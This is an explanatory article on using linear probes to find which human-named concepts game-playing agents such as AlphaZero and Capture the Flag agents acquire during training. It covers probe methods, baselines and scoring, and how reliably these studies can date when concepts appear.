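# Probing game-playing agents for the concepts they acquire in training

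## What does it mean to probe a game-playing agent for a concept?

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal numbers carry. A researcher chooses a property of the network's input, trains a small separate classifier to predict that property from those numbers, and checks how well the classifier does on new inputs. In chess, the property might be "the side to move can capture the opponent's queen". A network that has learned chess only by playing has never received that phrase or any label for it. If a simple classifier can still predict the property more accurately from the network's internal numbers than from the board alone, the network's computation has made that information easier to extract.

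The method came to games from research on language and images. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers because they take readings in many places without changing the network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept by example. To define stripes, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and a linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal numbers for the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary is the "concept activation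 vector". The user can then measure how sensitive the answer "zebra" is to stripes by computing how the network's output changes along that direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the heyday of probing for linguistic properties between 2016 and 2019. Studies of game-playing agents began to appear in the same period.

Games are well suited to probing because their rules are exact, so a short program can label a hundred thousand positions without a human looking at them, and because players have spent centuries naming the things that matter on a board. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose their agent partly because it had trained on no human games, so any human concept in it could not have come from human data.

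### From a position to a move

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, which in a board game is usually just the final result, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017 for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is the standard example in this literature. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe one network with two outputs:

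(**p**, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position. The policy **p** gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value v is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search instead of simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. It looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves with the network's help. Each trial run starts from the current position and works down a growing tree of continuations. At every branch, the search favours moves that it has seldom tried, that have a high policy probability, and that have led to positions with a high value. After many runs (800 per move in the training that McGrath and colleagues studied), AlphaZero turns the counts of how often it tried each move into new move probabilities, **π**, which are usually better than the network's own. This procedure is called Monte Carlo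 tree search because older programs finished each trial run with random moves. AlphaZero uses the network's value estimate instead.

Training closes the loop. In self-play the program plays both sides, choosing its moves by search, and the finished games become training material. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game. The first term pulls the value towards the result, the second pulls the policy towards the probabilities that the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small. Since the parameters start out random, the first games are close to nonsense.

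Probes examine only an agent's network, so a reader of probing studies has to distinguish the network alone from the network combined with search, which is far stronger. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) puts the contribution of search in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, at around 2,000 Elo points, when a lead of just 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one. Probes cannot detect what the search works out during a game unless training has incorporated it into the network's parameters.

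Other agents follow the same outline with some parts changed. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game in a three-dimensional world. Their network takes in screen pixels and produces simulated gamepad actions and a value estimate. It has no tree search, and it carries an internal state from one moment to the next because a single screen shows only a small part of the game. The team trained a population of 30 agents that played with and against each other, rather than using pure self-play. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. That agent also has no tree search, but it runs several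 rounds of internal computation before each move.

### The probing procedure

A deep network computes its outputs in stages called layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. In the chess network of McGrath and colleagues, the input consists of 119 grids of eight by eight numbers, which record the current position, the positions over the previous seven half-moves, castling rights and similar details. The input passes through twenty layers, each with 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, and then through two output sections, one for policy and one for value. The team trained the network for a million steps and saved a copy, or checkpoint, every thousand steps.

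Probing starts with a concept, which in the chess study is any function that takes a position and returns a number. The function for "has the bishop pair" returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return a graded score, such as how mobile one side's pieces are compared with the other's. McGrath and colleagues took many of their functions from the hand-written evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more themselves.

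Researchers next need labelled positions. The chess team drew 100,000 games from an archive of human play, computed the concept values for every position in them, and then removed duplicate positions. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They built artificial boards with and without each pattern, 2,500 per concept. Jaderberg and colleagues took the true state of the game from the game engine and turned it into 200 yes-or-no features, such as "Do I have the flag?". The Sokoban labels record what the agent will do later, such as which direction it will next push a box off a given square, so the researchers could fill them in only after the episode had ended.

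The researcher then freezes the network, runs the labelled positions through it and records the activations **z** of one layer. On these the researcher fits a linear probe. For a graded concept it predicts

**w** · **z** + b

that is, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. For a yes-or-no concept the same sum goes through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns it into a probability. Fitting changes only the weights **w** and the constant b, never the network. With 16,384 weights and roughly a hundred thousand training positions, a chess probe could easily latch on to accidents in the data, so McGrath and colleagues added a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero.

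Researchers score each probe on positions that were not used to fit it. They repeat the procedure for every layer, checkpoint and concept, which produces a grid of scores for each concept by network depth and training time. Because the positions and the fitting method stay the same, a difference in scores between two checkpoints must come from the network. Researchers can therefore date when a concept appears during training.

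Researchers use a simple classifier because a more powerful one might learn the concept itself. Given enough examples, a large neural network can learn to detect a threatened queen from the board position alone, so its success wouldn't show that the agent had learned the concept. But a linear probe misses information that a layer encodes nonlinearly, and researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be.

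No layer can contain more information about a position than the input did, because computation can only lose or rearrange information. But rearranging information can make it easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code contains everything in the picture, but a person couldn't recognize the lion from it quickly enough to escape. A probe measures how easily the information in a layer can be used. A concept is decodable from a layer if a probe can predict it clearly better than the chosen baseline does.

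### Scores

Four measures recur in these studies.

For graded concepts, the usual measure is r-squared, the coefficient of determination. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's summed squared errors to those of a baseline that always predicts the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 0.

For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing is right half the time. They reported normalised accuracy, which is twice the accuracy minus one. Guessing therefore scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, which makes these scores roughly comparable to those for graded concepts.

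Jaderberg and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing yields an AUC of 0.5, so an AUC of 0.7 is less impressive than a normalised accuracy of 0.7.

Macro F1 is useful when there are several classes and some are much more common than others. In Sokoban, the agent never again touches most squares, so "never" is by far the most common label. Suppose it covers 90% of squares and four directions share the rest. A useless probe that always predicts "never" would be 90% accurate. For each class, F1 combines the fraction of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct with the fraction of the class's true cases that it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores, weighting every class equally. The useless probe scores about 0.95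 for "never" and 0 for each direction, so its macro F1 is about 0.19.

### Baselines

A score means little until one knows what a probe could have managed without the agent's learned computation. Researchers use three main comparisons.

One baseline is a probe on the raw input. Some concepts can be read directly from the board, such as the number of pawns, which is a sum over one of the input grids. A linear probe can find it without the network. If a probe on a layer's activations scores no better than the probe on the input, the layer has added nothing that the probe can detect.

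Another comparison is with a probe on an untrained network. Random layers mix their inputs in thousands of ways, and some of the mixtures happen to be useful. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, describe this comparison as a lower bound that helps separate what the model has learned from other causes of a good score.

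The remaining baseline is a scrambled control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised for language in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising the words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Lovering and colleagues adapted the idea to Hex by scrambling the boards instead of the labels. They rearranged the cells at random, using the same rearrangement for every board, so that the stones carried the same information but no longer formed any pattern that matters in the game.

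### An example with numbers

In an example with invented figures, two probes predict whether the concept "the side to move can capture the opponent's queen" is present in each of 1,000 held-out positions, half of them positive. A probe on the activations of layer 10 classifies 900 correctly, so its accuracy is 0.9 and its normalised score is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A probe on the raw board classifies 700 correctly, for a normalised score of 0.4.

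With this many positions, the gap is far too large to be chance. It suggests that somewhere in its first ten layers the network combines information about pieces and squares that is relevant to queen captures, and that a weighted sum can detect the result. This is informative because the input grids show where the queen is but not whether anything attacks it, which has to be computed later.

Training may not be responsible for the gap. If a probe on the same layer before training got 860 right, a score of 0.72, most of the advantage would come from random mixing. The layer may also represent a related concept instead, such as "the opponent's queen has strayed far from home", which would often give the same answer. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the network has four fifths of the concept, and McGrath and colleagues concede that no clear line between 0 and 1 separates absent concepts from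 present ones. The balanced data also make the probe look more reliable than it would be on positions from real games. If queens were capturable in only 2% of those positions, a probe that errs one time in ten on either class would raise about five false alarms for every correct detection.

Most importantly, the gap does not show whether the network uses the information. This caution is now routine. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, includes it in its basic description of probing.

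### Three dates in the life of a skill

For anyone who wants to follow learning over time, that last doubt splits the question "when did the agent learn this?" into three.

The concept becomes decodable at the first checkpoint where a probe clearly beats its baseline. The network begins to use the concept when this information starts to affect its outputs. To find that checkpoint, the researcher changes the activations, for instance along the direction the probe found, and checks whether the agent's choice of move changes as predicted. The agent shows the skill in play when it passes a behavioural test, a situation constructed so that its moves reveal whether it can apply the concept. In Hex, where each player tries to link two opposite edges of the board, two stones can form a "bridge" with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the stones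 connect. Lovering and colleagues set up boards where the opponent fills one of a bridge's two cells and the agent loses unless it fills the other.

The dates need not come in this order. Information can be present in the activations for a long time without affecting any move. A network can also use a concept before its play shows it, if other considerations still outweigh the concept in the choice of move. In agents with a tree search, display may even come first, because the search can find the right move in a position where the network's own policy would miss it. The result of a behavioural test can therefore depend on whether it examines the network alone or the network with its search.

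The lead time of a concept is the amount of training between when a probe can first decode it and when the matching skill appears in the agent's behaviour. If a probe succeeds from step 20,000 and the agent passes the behavioural test from step 50,000, the lead time is 30,000 steps. It is negative if the behaviour comes first. The lead time depends on the threshold a researcher chooses for success. Lovering and colleagues counted a first improvement once a result had risen 5% above its baseline, and a stricter threshold could move the two dates by different amounts. They also had only 21 checkpoints, so they would have missed any lead shorter than the interval between two of them.

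## When do chess concepts appear inside AlphaZero?

Many of the human chess concepts that McGrath and colleagues looked for become decodable around step 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, and its choice of opening moves changes abruptly in the same stretch of training. The 2021 preprint of their study and the 2022 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* differ on when some changes occur in training, which affects what the study can establish about their order.

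### Concepts borrowed from a chess engine

Stockfish 8, the source of many of the concepts, evaluates a position by adding up terms that its programmers wrote by hand to get a total score. The material term counts the pieces, weighted by their worth, and the imbalance term adjusts that count for particular combinations of pieces. Other terms score how freely the pieces can move (mobility), how exposed the kings are (king safety), which pieces are under attack (threats), and how much room a side has behind its pawns (space). In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, the chess journalist Doggers gives a total of 0.25 as an example of a slight advantage for White and −1.48 as an example of a big advantage for Black.

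The 116 concepts that the team programmed itself include narrower patterns, such as forks (one piece attacks two others at once), pins (a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it) and details of the pawn structure. Each is an exact function of the position. An early reader on the AI Alignment Forum considered the work by McGrath and colleagues a significant advance, but worried that the approach would be hard to apply to fuzzier domains where nobody can write such functions reliably.

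The team chose Stockfish 8, an older version, because newer versions evaluate positions with a neural network. It was also the version that Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had compared with AlphaZero in their 2019 book *Game Changer*, so the team could compare the probing results with what these two strong players had seen in the games.

For each graded concept, the team trained its probes on 100,000 positions from human games and used another 30,000 each for tuning and testing. Rare yes-or-no concepts had fewer positive examples, so their training sets were smaller, with a minimum of 50,363 positions. The team used the same human positions for every checkpoint, including early ones whose own games looked nothing like human chess. An early checkpoint may therefore score low partly because the network's training had included few positions like these.

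### The what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues plot the results for each concept (the "what") as a surface, which they call a what-when-where plot. One horizontal axis shows training steps (the "when") and the other shows network depth (the "where"), from 0 for the raw input to 20 for the last layer before the policy and value outputs. The height at each point is the test score of a separate probe, fitted to that layer of that checkpoint.

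Two edges of the surface serve as baselines: layer 0, where the probe has only the raw input, and step 0, where the network is untrained. If the surface is low along both edges and high in the interior, training has made the concept decodable.

As a third control, the team fitted probes to random labels, and these probes scored zero everywhere. This rules out a procedural fault that would produce good scores without any real signal, but it does not measure how much of a real concept the probe itself has learned. The team had removed duplicate positions, so memorising random labels could not help a probe on the test set. In Hewitt and Liang's language experiments, a word kept its random label wherever it occurred, so a probe that had memorised the labels could do well on new text.

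At least for graded concepts, a rise in the surface means exactly that an observer who can only take weighted sums of the network's activations can find out more about the concept. This is because R-squared is proportional to predictive V-information, which measures how much an observer with limited computing power can find out about a concept.

### The rise around 32,000 steps

On many of the surfaces, scores stay low at every depth until about step 32,000, 3% of the way through training. After that, they rise steeply over the early layers and usually level off by about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network finishes the computations relevant to these concepts fairly early, and that the later layers either select moves or compute features that their list of concepts does not cover.

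McGrath and colleagues found that a probe could decode the Stockfish total score from AlphaZero early in training. By step 64,000, the probe's r-squared had passed 0.75, meaning its squared errors were less than a quarter of those from always guessing the average. In the fully trained network, the probe did best at layer 10, halfway through.

The score for one concept, whether the opponent could checkmate the side to move on the next turn, keeps rising through the whole depth of the network instead of levelling off. Recognising such a threat means working out what the opponent's possible moves would lead to, so it is reasonable that it takes more layers than recognising a check that is already on the board. The team calls this arguable evidence of one-step planning. Evidence for look-ahead over several moves came later, from a different chess network.

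### Why some concepts peak early and then fade

Some concepts become easier to predict from AlphaZero's layers during training and then harder. After roughly 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from the later layers. Its threats score also becomes easier and then harder to predict as AlphaZero gets stronger. Imbalance can be decoded from early layers but not from the last one.

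AlphaZero's architecture makes this fading more surprising than it would be in an ordinary stack of layers. Each of the twenty layers is a residual block, which does not replace the activations it receives but adds something to them:

**z**₍d+1₎ = **z**₍d₎ + f₍d₎(**z**₍d₎)

Here **z**₍d₎ stands for the activations at depth d and f₍d₎ for the block's own computation. If a block adds nothing relevant to a concept, the concept stays as readable as it was. It becomes less readable only if later blocks add something that cancels or obscures it.

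One plausible reason a concept could become less readable with depth is that the policy and value outputs use only the last layer, so an intermediate result no longer needs to be readable once later blocks have used it. For example, the network might use a piece count to judge whether an attack is worth a sacrificed rook, and after that it no longer needs the count itself.

The other reason is that AlphaZero's evaluation comes to differ from Stockfish's. The probes predict the value Stockfish's formula gives for material. A network that learns a better way to value pieces in context could move away from that formula while its grasp of material improves. This would explain a fall over training time, when the same layer predicts Stockfish's value less well at a later checkpoint. Doggers links it to an observation in *Game Changer*, drawn from the games, that AlphaZero seems to treat material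 imbalance differently from Stockfish 8. The probes cannot separate the two explanations, and both may hold, but neither implies that AlphaZero has forgotten something.

### Queens about to fall

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the predictions of the total-score probe at layer 10 of the fully trained network differed most from Stockfish's score. They kept the worst 0.05% of the test set, about 15 positions out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

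The team's explanation is that the two programs search differently. When captures are available, Stockfish extends its search until the exchange is over, so its evaluation function never has to evaluate a position in the middle of one. If the function is applied to such a position anyway, it counts the black queen as if it were safe. AlphaZero doesn't extend its search this way, so one of its trial runs may stop halfway through an exchange, and the value estimate then has to account for the queen's imminent capture. The network must therefore have some minimal look-ahead built in, and the activations the probe uses already discount the queen.

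This remains a hypothesis based on a dozen positions. The researchers did not search for a flattering example, though. The blog post *Natural abstractions and AlphaZero* offers the same reading and notes that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried. If this reading is right, Stockfish's static score was unreliable in these positions and the probe scored lower for disagreeing with it, so a probe score below 1 doesn't necessarily reflect a shortfall in the network.

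### When the concepts start to count in the value estimate

A probe predicts a concept from the network. McGrath and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction and predicted the network's value output from the concepts. At each checkpoint they fitted

v̂ = tanh(**w** · **c** + b)

where **c** is a list of concept scores for a position, **w** is a list of weights, one per concept, and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the range of AlphaZero's value output v. The fit makes v̂ as close as possible to v over 100,000 positions. A large weight means that the network's evaluation moves with the concept when the other concepts on the list stay fixed.

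In the simplest case, the list contains only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose a pawn has an invented weight of 0.2 and the other pieces have their textbook multiples of it, which are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A player with an extra rook but one knight fewer is then ahead by (5 − 3) × 0.2 = 0.4, and the predicted value is tanh(0.4), or about 0.38. The team divided each fitted weight by the pawn's weight to express piece values in pawns, as chess players do. By about training step 128,000, these values had settled close to the textbook ones. Nobody had given AlphaZero these numbers, which follow from what tends to win games.

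A second analysis used six of Stockfish's terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The team first rescaled them to make their weights comparable. Material dominates early in training, then levels off and loses some of its weight as mobility and king safety gain. Doggers compares this to the way people learn the game. Imbalance gets a very small weight at 32,000 steps and soon drops back to about zero. This fits the probing result that imbalance cannot be decoded from the last layer, the only layer the value output uses.

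The two versions of the study give different figures for when material starts to count. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues put it at about 16,000 training steps. In the published article, they report that the weights for material and space differ significantly from zero as early as step 2,000, and that AlphaZero learns the importance of material largely between steps 10,000 and 30,000. These findings are compatible, because a weight can be reliably above zero long before it is large. But the step at which AlphaZero appears to learn even the most basic concept in chess varies more than tenfold depending on the criterion.

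King safety, threats and mobility come later by either standard. Their weights become significant only after 8,000 steps and grow substantially from 32,000 onwards, which is also when their probe scores rise sharply. So as far as this study can resolve, these concepts become decodable and begin to track the network's evaluation at about the same time.

The value regression bears more directly than a probe on whether AlphaZero uses a concept, because it concerns an output that guides the search. But it still shows only a correlation. The six terms tend to be correlated in human games, and a weight on king safety could reflect a related factor outside the list. Nobody changed the activations for king safety to see whether the value estimate also changed.

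### How the opening moves changed

To study behaviour, the team first examined opening moves. They used the network's policy without tree search, so the opening data and the probes both describe the network itself.

Chess players write the first moves as "1. e4" (White advances the king's pawn two squares) or "1. d4" (the same with the queen's pawn). White has 20 legal first moves. A standard measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over them is entropy,

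H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of move i. Twenty equally likely moves give log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, and this is where the untrained network starts. After a million steps, the entropy was 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in the three training runs that McGrath and colleagues compared. The average of 2.86 bits corresponds to choosing evenly among about seven moves.

AlphaZero forms most of its opening preferences quickly. McGrath and colleagues found that its policy stays roughly uniform for the first 25,000 training steps. Then 1. d4 and 1. e4 take over within about 30,000 steps, with 1. e4 adopted in only 10,000 of them, or 1% of the training. After 1. e4 e5, where Black answers with the same pawn move, the policy briefly gives weight to 2. d4 before it settles on the knight move 2. Nf3, the usual human choice. Black's four most respected replies to 1. e4 (c5, c6, e5 and e6) start with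 a combined probability of 20%, because all twenty possible moves are about equally likely, and rise to 80% between steps 25,000 and 60,000.

Human first moves became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less so. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, almost everyone opened with 1. e4, and the entropy of first moves was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had grown to 1.87 bits in top-level play. The team offers no firm explanation for the contrast with AlphaZero. The human and AlphaZero entropies are not quite comparable, since AlphaZero's describes the spread of a single network's policy and the human figure describes the habits of a population of players, most of whom had learned from each other. AlphaZero's record also includes its time as a beginner, whereas the human archive consists mainly of games by people who already played well. AlphaZero also trains on fast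 games with deliberate randomness to encourage exploration, so the team warns against reading too much into its preference for 1. d4 late in training.

McGrath and colleagues relate AlphaZero's openings to the probe results, and suggest that the network first learns what pieces are worth, then picks up basic opening knowledge in a burst, and then refines it over hundreds of thousands of training steps. A plausible explanation is that the policy learns from the search, which depends on the value estimate. Until that estimate can distinguish slightly better positions from slightly worse ones, the search has little basis for favouring any first move.

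### A world champion reads the games

The team also took four checkpoints from a single training run, at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, and had each play 100 games against the next. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the study's authors, wrote down how he thought their play differed before he had seen the paper's other results.

The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000. Kramnik judged that the weaker version had only a crude idea of material. It misjudged complicated positions, made bad exchanges and lost because it had fewer pieces left. The stronger version had a solid grasp of material and exploited this weakness.

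The version of AlphaZero from 64,000 training steps won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Kramnik saw the main difference in king safety. He thought the weaker version underestimated attacks on its own king, including those for which the opponent had made a long-term sacrifice, and overestimated its own attacks. He added that the stronger version seemed somewhat better at everything.

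The last pairing was closer. McGrath and colleagues report 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the 128,000-step version, but these add up to 80 games, so there must be a misprint. King safety came up again, as the later version was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material. Kramnik noticed less of a difference in quiet positions and in the endgame.

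His account agrees with the value regression, which also has material first and king safety later. The agreement is some evidence for that order because he reached his view without seeing the regression, but his account is still one expert's impression of one training run. If the versions played with tree search, as AlphaZero normally does, the games reflect the skill of both the network and the search, while the probes and the opening record concern the network alone.

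Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero develops tactical skill before positional skill. Tactics are short forcing sequences of captures, checks and threats, and positional play is about lasting advantages such as a sound pawn structure. The team tested this with matches that started from two sets of openings. According to Doggers, the tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, and the positional set included the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. If Kramnik was right, the later checkpoint's lead should depend on the kind of opening, and that dependence should change as training goes on.

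The results do little to settle the question. McGrath and colleagues reported Elo gaps for the two sets of 365 and 343 points in one pairing of checkpoints, and 152 and 123 in the other. In a 100-game match, chance alone can easily move such an estimate by 30 or 40 points, so differences of 22 and 29 points are too small to be strong evidence. The team called the evidence circumstantial and said that the order of skills needed further work.

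### What repeated when training started over

The order in which AlphaZero learns concepts is more interesting if it recurs when training starts from different random parameters. To check this, the team produced a full set of what-when-where plots for a second training run and based the value regression on three runs, with three samples from each. The general order of material first, then mobility, threats and king safety, comes from this pooled data. In all three runs of the opening analysis, the policy started nearly uniform and narrowed to a handful of respectable first moves.

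Specific preferences did not always repeat. The clearest case is the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Many players today consider two replies equally good for Black, the pawn move 3…a6 and the knight move 3…Nf6, known as the Berlin defence. For a long time experts thought the Berlin slightly inferior. It became fashionable after Kramnik used it to good effect in his 2000 title match against Garry Kasparov. After a million steps, four training runs of AlphaZero gave these probabilities:

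| Training run | 3…a6 | 3…Nf6 (Berlin) | 3…Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two runs ended up strongly preferring one reply, and two the other. McGrath and colleagues take the split as support for the human opinion that neither move is clearly better. The preferences are probably so strong because self-play reinforces itself. If two moves are about equally good, the one with a small early lead gets played more, which gives the network more practice in the resulting positions. In the run that the team traced in detail, the Berlin became the preferred reply at around 100,000 training steps, well after the standard first moves were established.

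Nenad Tomašev, who co-wrote the study, told Doggers that there was some stability across runs but that "it is by no means absolute", since the progression sometimes looked a little different. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the results also depend on the training settings, so step 32,000 has no special meaning for another chess network, even one with the same architecture.

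The repeats also cover only concepts that people had already named. The team made a first attempt to find others by factorising the activations, but most of the factors from the later layers remained unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published in *PNAS* in 2025, describes a later search for chess concepts beyond human knowledge.

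### Did the concepts come before the play?

Probe scores, value weights, opening moves and match results all change fast between roughly 16,000 and 64,000 training steps. This shared timing does not establish that AlphaZero first formed the concepts and then began to play by them. McGrath and colleagues suggest something close to this when they hypothesize that the turning point in the openings is where the network "potentially 'understands' the right concepts", but they do not test the hypothesis.

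Such a test would compare a concept with the matching skill. For "the side to move can capture the opponent's queen", it would use positions where taking the queen is the right move and record when the policy starts to choose it. The behavioural evidence here is much broader. A preference for 1. e4 may depend on mobility, space, king safety and other factors, and a match result depends on every aspect of play. A commenter on the LessWrong forum raised roughly this problem with McGrath and colleagues, asking whether AlphaZero's performance should jump on particular kinds of puzzle if it learned concepts step by step. The team had not run puzzles matched to the concepts it studied, so it could not say whether such jumps occurred.

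The spacing of the probed checkpoints also limits how precisely concepts can be dated. The team saved a network every 1,000 steps, but the paper does not list which ones they probed. Several of the dates it gives for concepts (2,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps) are 1,000 times a power of two. Others, such as the range from 10,000 to 30,000 for material, do not fit this pattern, so the spacing remains uncertain. If each probed checkpoint was about twice as far into training as the one before, only the one at 32,000 steps falls between 25,000 and 60,000, when the standard openings arrive. Concepts that became decodable at steps 17,000 and 31,000 would then both first be detected at 32,000.

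A lead of 10,000 steps would be easy to miss at that spacing, and the whole adoption of 1. e4 took 10,000 steps. The saved networks were much closer together, with about 35 checkpoints in the opening window alone. Probing those networks and testing them on a set of puzzles for each concept would have given the two dates needed to calculate a lead time.

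## What do agents in three-dimensional games learn about their world, and in what order?

Jaderberg and colleagues' Capture the Flag agents first learned about their own base, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and their teammate's situation. Each agent sees only a small part of the game at a time, so it has to remember or infer much of what the researchers probed for, such as whether a teammate elsewhere on the map is carrying the flag.

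Researchers have also read the internal states of OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, and of DeepMind's XLand agents, which play many games in generated worlds. They followed OpenAI Five through training but examined only the finished XLand agent, so the XLand results don't show the order in which it learned concepts.

### A game with changing rewards

In Capture the Flag, each team tries to take the other's flag and carry it home. A capture counts only if the team's own flag is at its base. Players can tag opponents, who then return to their own base after a delay. A tagged flag carrier drops the flag, which is "stray" until someone touches it. The maps come from a generator, so an agent gains little by memorising any one layout.

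When Jaderberg and colleagues rewarded agents only for winning the match, the agents learned nothing. The researchers therefore rewarded or penalised each agent for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, and let the size of these rewards evolve. Agents that did badly against others in the population copied the parameters and reward settings of better ones, sometimes with small random changes. Early in training, picking up the opponent's flag earned a large reward. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when an opponent captured the flag doubled. Such shifts can simultaneously change what an agent learns and how it plays.

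### Forty questions at five moments

The team probed for 200 features, made up of 40 questions about the game, each asked about five moments from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. The agent acts 15 times a second, so "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" covers at most the next 1.3 seconds. A probe could answer many such questions correctly from the agent's current position and direction, without any sign of a longer plan.

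The agent has two recurrent networks, one that updates at every step and one that updates only every several steps. The probes received the internal states of both. The team fitted a logistic regression for each feature on 4.5 million game situations and tested it on held-out episodes. Splitting the data by episode is important in a video game because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If frames from the same episode were in both the training and test sets, a probe could score well by recognising the episode.

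For the feature "both flags are stray", the probe reached an AUC of 91% on the main agent and 70% on an agent trained by self-play, where guessing would give 50%. The team cites this as an example of how well the main agent's internal state encodes features related to the past. But the self-play agent also had a single recurrent network, always played with copies of itself, and used the game's standard points as rewards, so the comparison can't show which of these differences improved the representation. The team also probed an untrained copy of the main agent, which is a better control for what training added.

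These figures come from the 2018 preprint of the study, which was published in *Science* in 2019. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the team's summary of the published version, again describes single neurons that code for game situations and agents that followed their teammates more, then less, over 450,000 training games.

### Why the home base might come first

The preprint doesn't explain the order of learning it reports, but part of the explanation may be visual. On indoor maps, the generator colours the red team's base red, the blue team's base blue, other rooms grey and corridors yellow. Each player also starts the game at its own base and returns there whenever an opponent tags it. Even a weak agent sees its own base often, and recognising it takes little more than detecting a colour. The agent can learn about the opponent's base only after crossing the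 map, and it can pick up a flag only once it gets there.

The game displays the player's team and flag status on the screen, so an agent can read some facts about the flags directly instead of working them out from events. For one neuron that responds when an opponent is holding a flag, the researchers computed which pixels its activation was most sensitive to. At first these pixels showed the opponent carrying the flag. After the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, they were in the on-screen display. The researchers did not report a baseline probe on the raw pixels.

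Jaderberg and colleagues stress that they never trained the agents to model these features and that the knowledge arose "purely through RL-based training". No loss term used the 200 feature labels. But one of the agents' two auxiliary training tasks was to predict upcoming rewards, and the network also received its previous reward as an input. Since the rewards marked events such as a teammate picking up the flag, the training signal was closely related to several of the features.

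### From many neurons to one

The finished agent has a neuron that is active if and only if its teammate is holding the flag. After about 45,000 games, this information was already present but spread over many neurons. The highly selective neuron appeared at around 200,000 games.

To find such neurons, the team recorded 100 episodes against scripted opponents and fitted the simplest possible decision tree, which picks one neuron and one threshold. If that rule classified more than 97% of the 450,000 recorded steps correctly, they called the neuron "distinctly selective". The main agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. The situations these neurons tracked included the agent's own flag being taken and the agent waiting to return to play.

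The 97% criterion is easier to meet for rare situations, because a rule that always answered "no" would be right most of the time. This is unlikely to explain the whole finding, since the team's plots show the neurons' activations separating clearly between situations. A balanced measure would still have been more informative.

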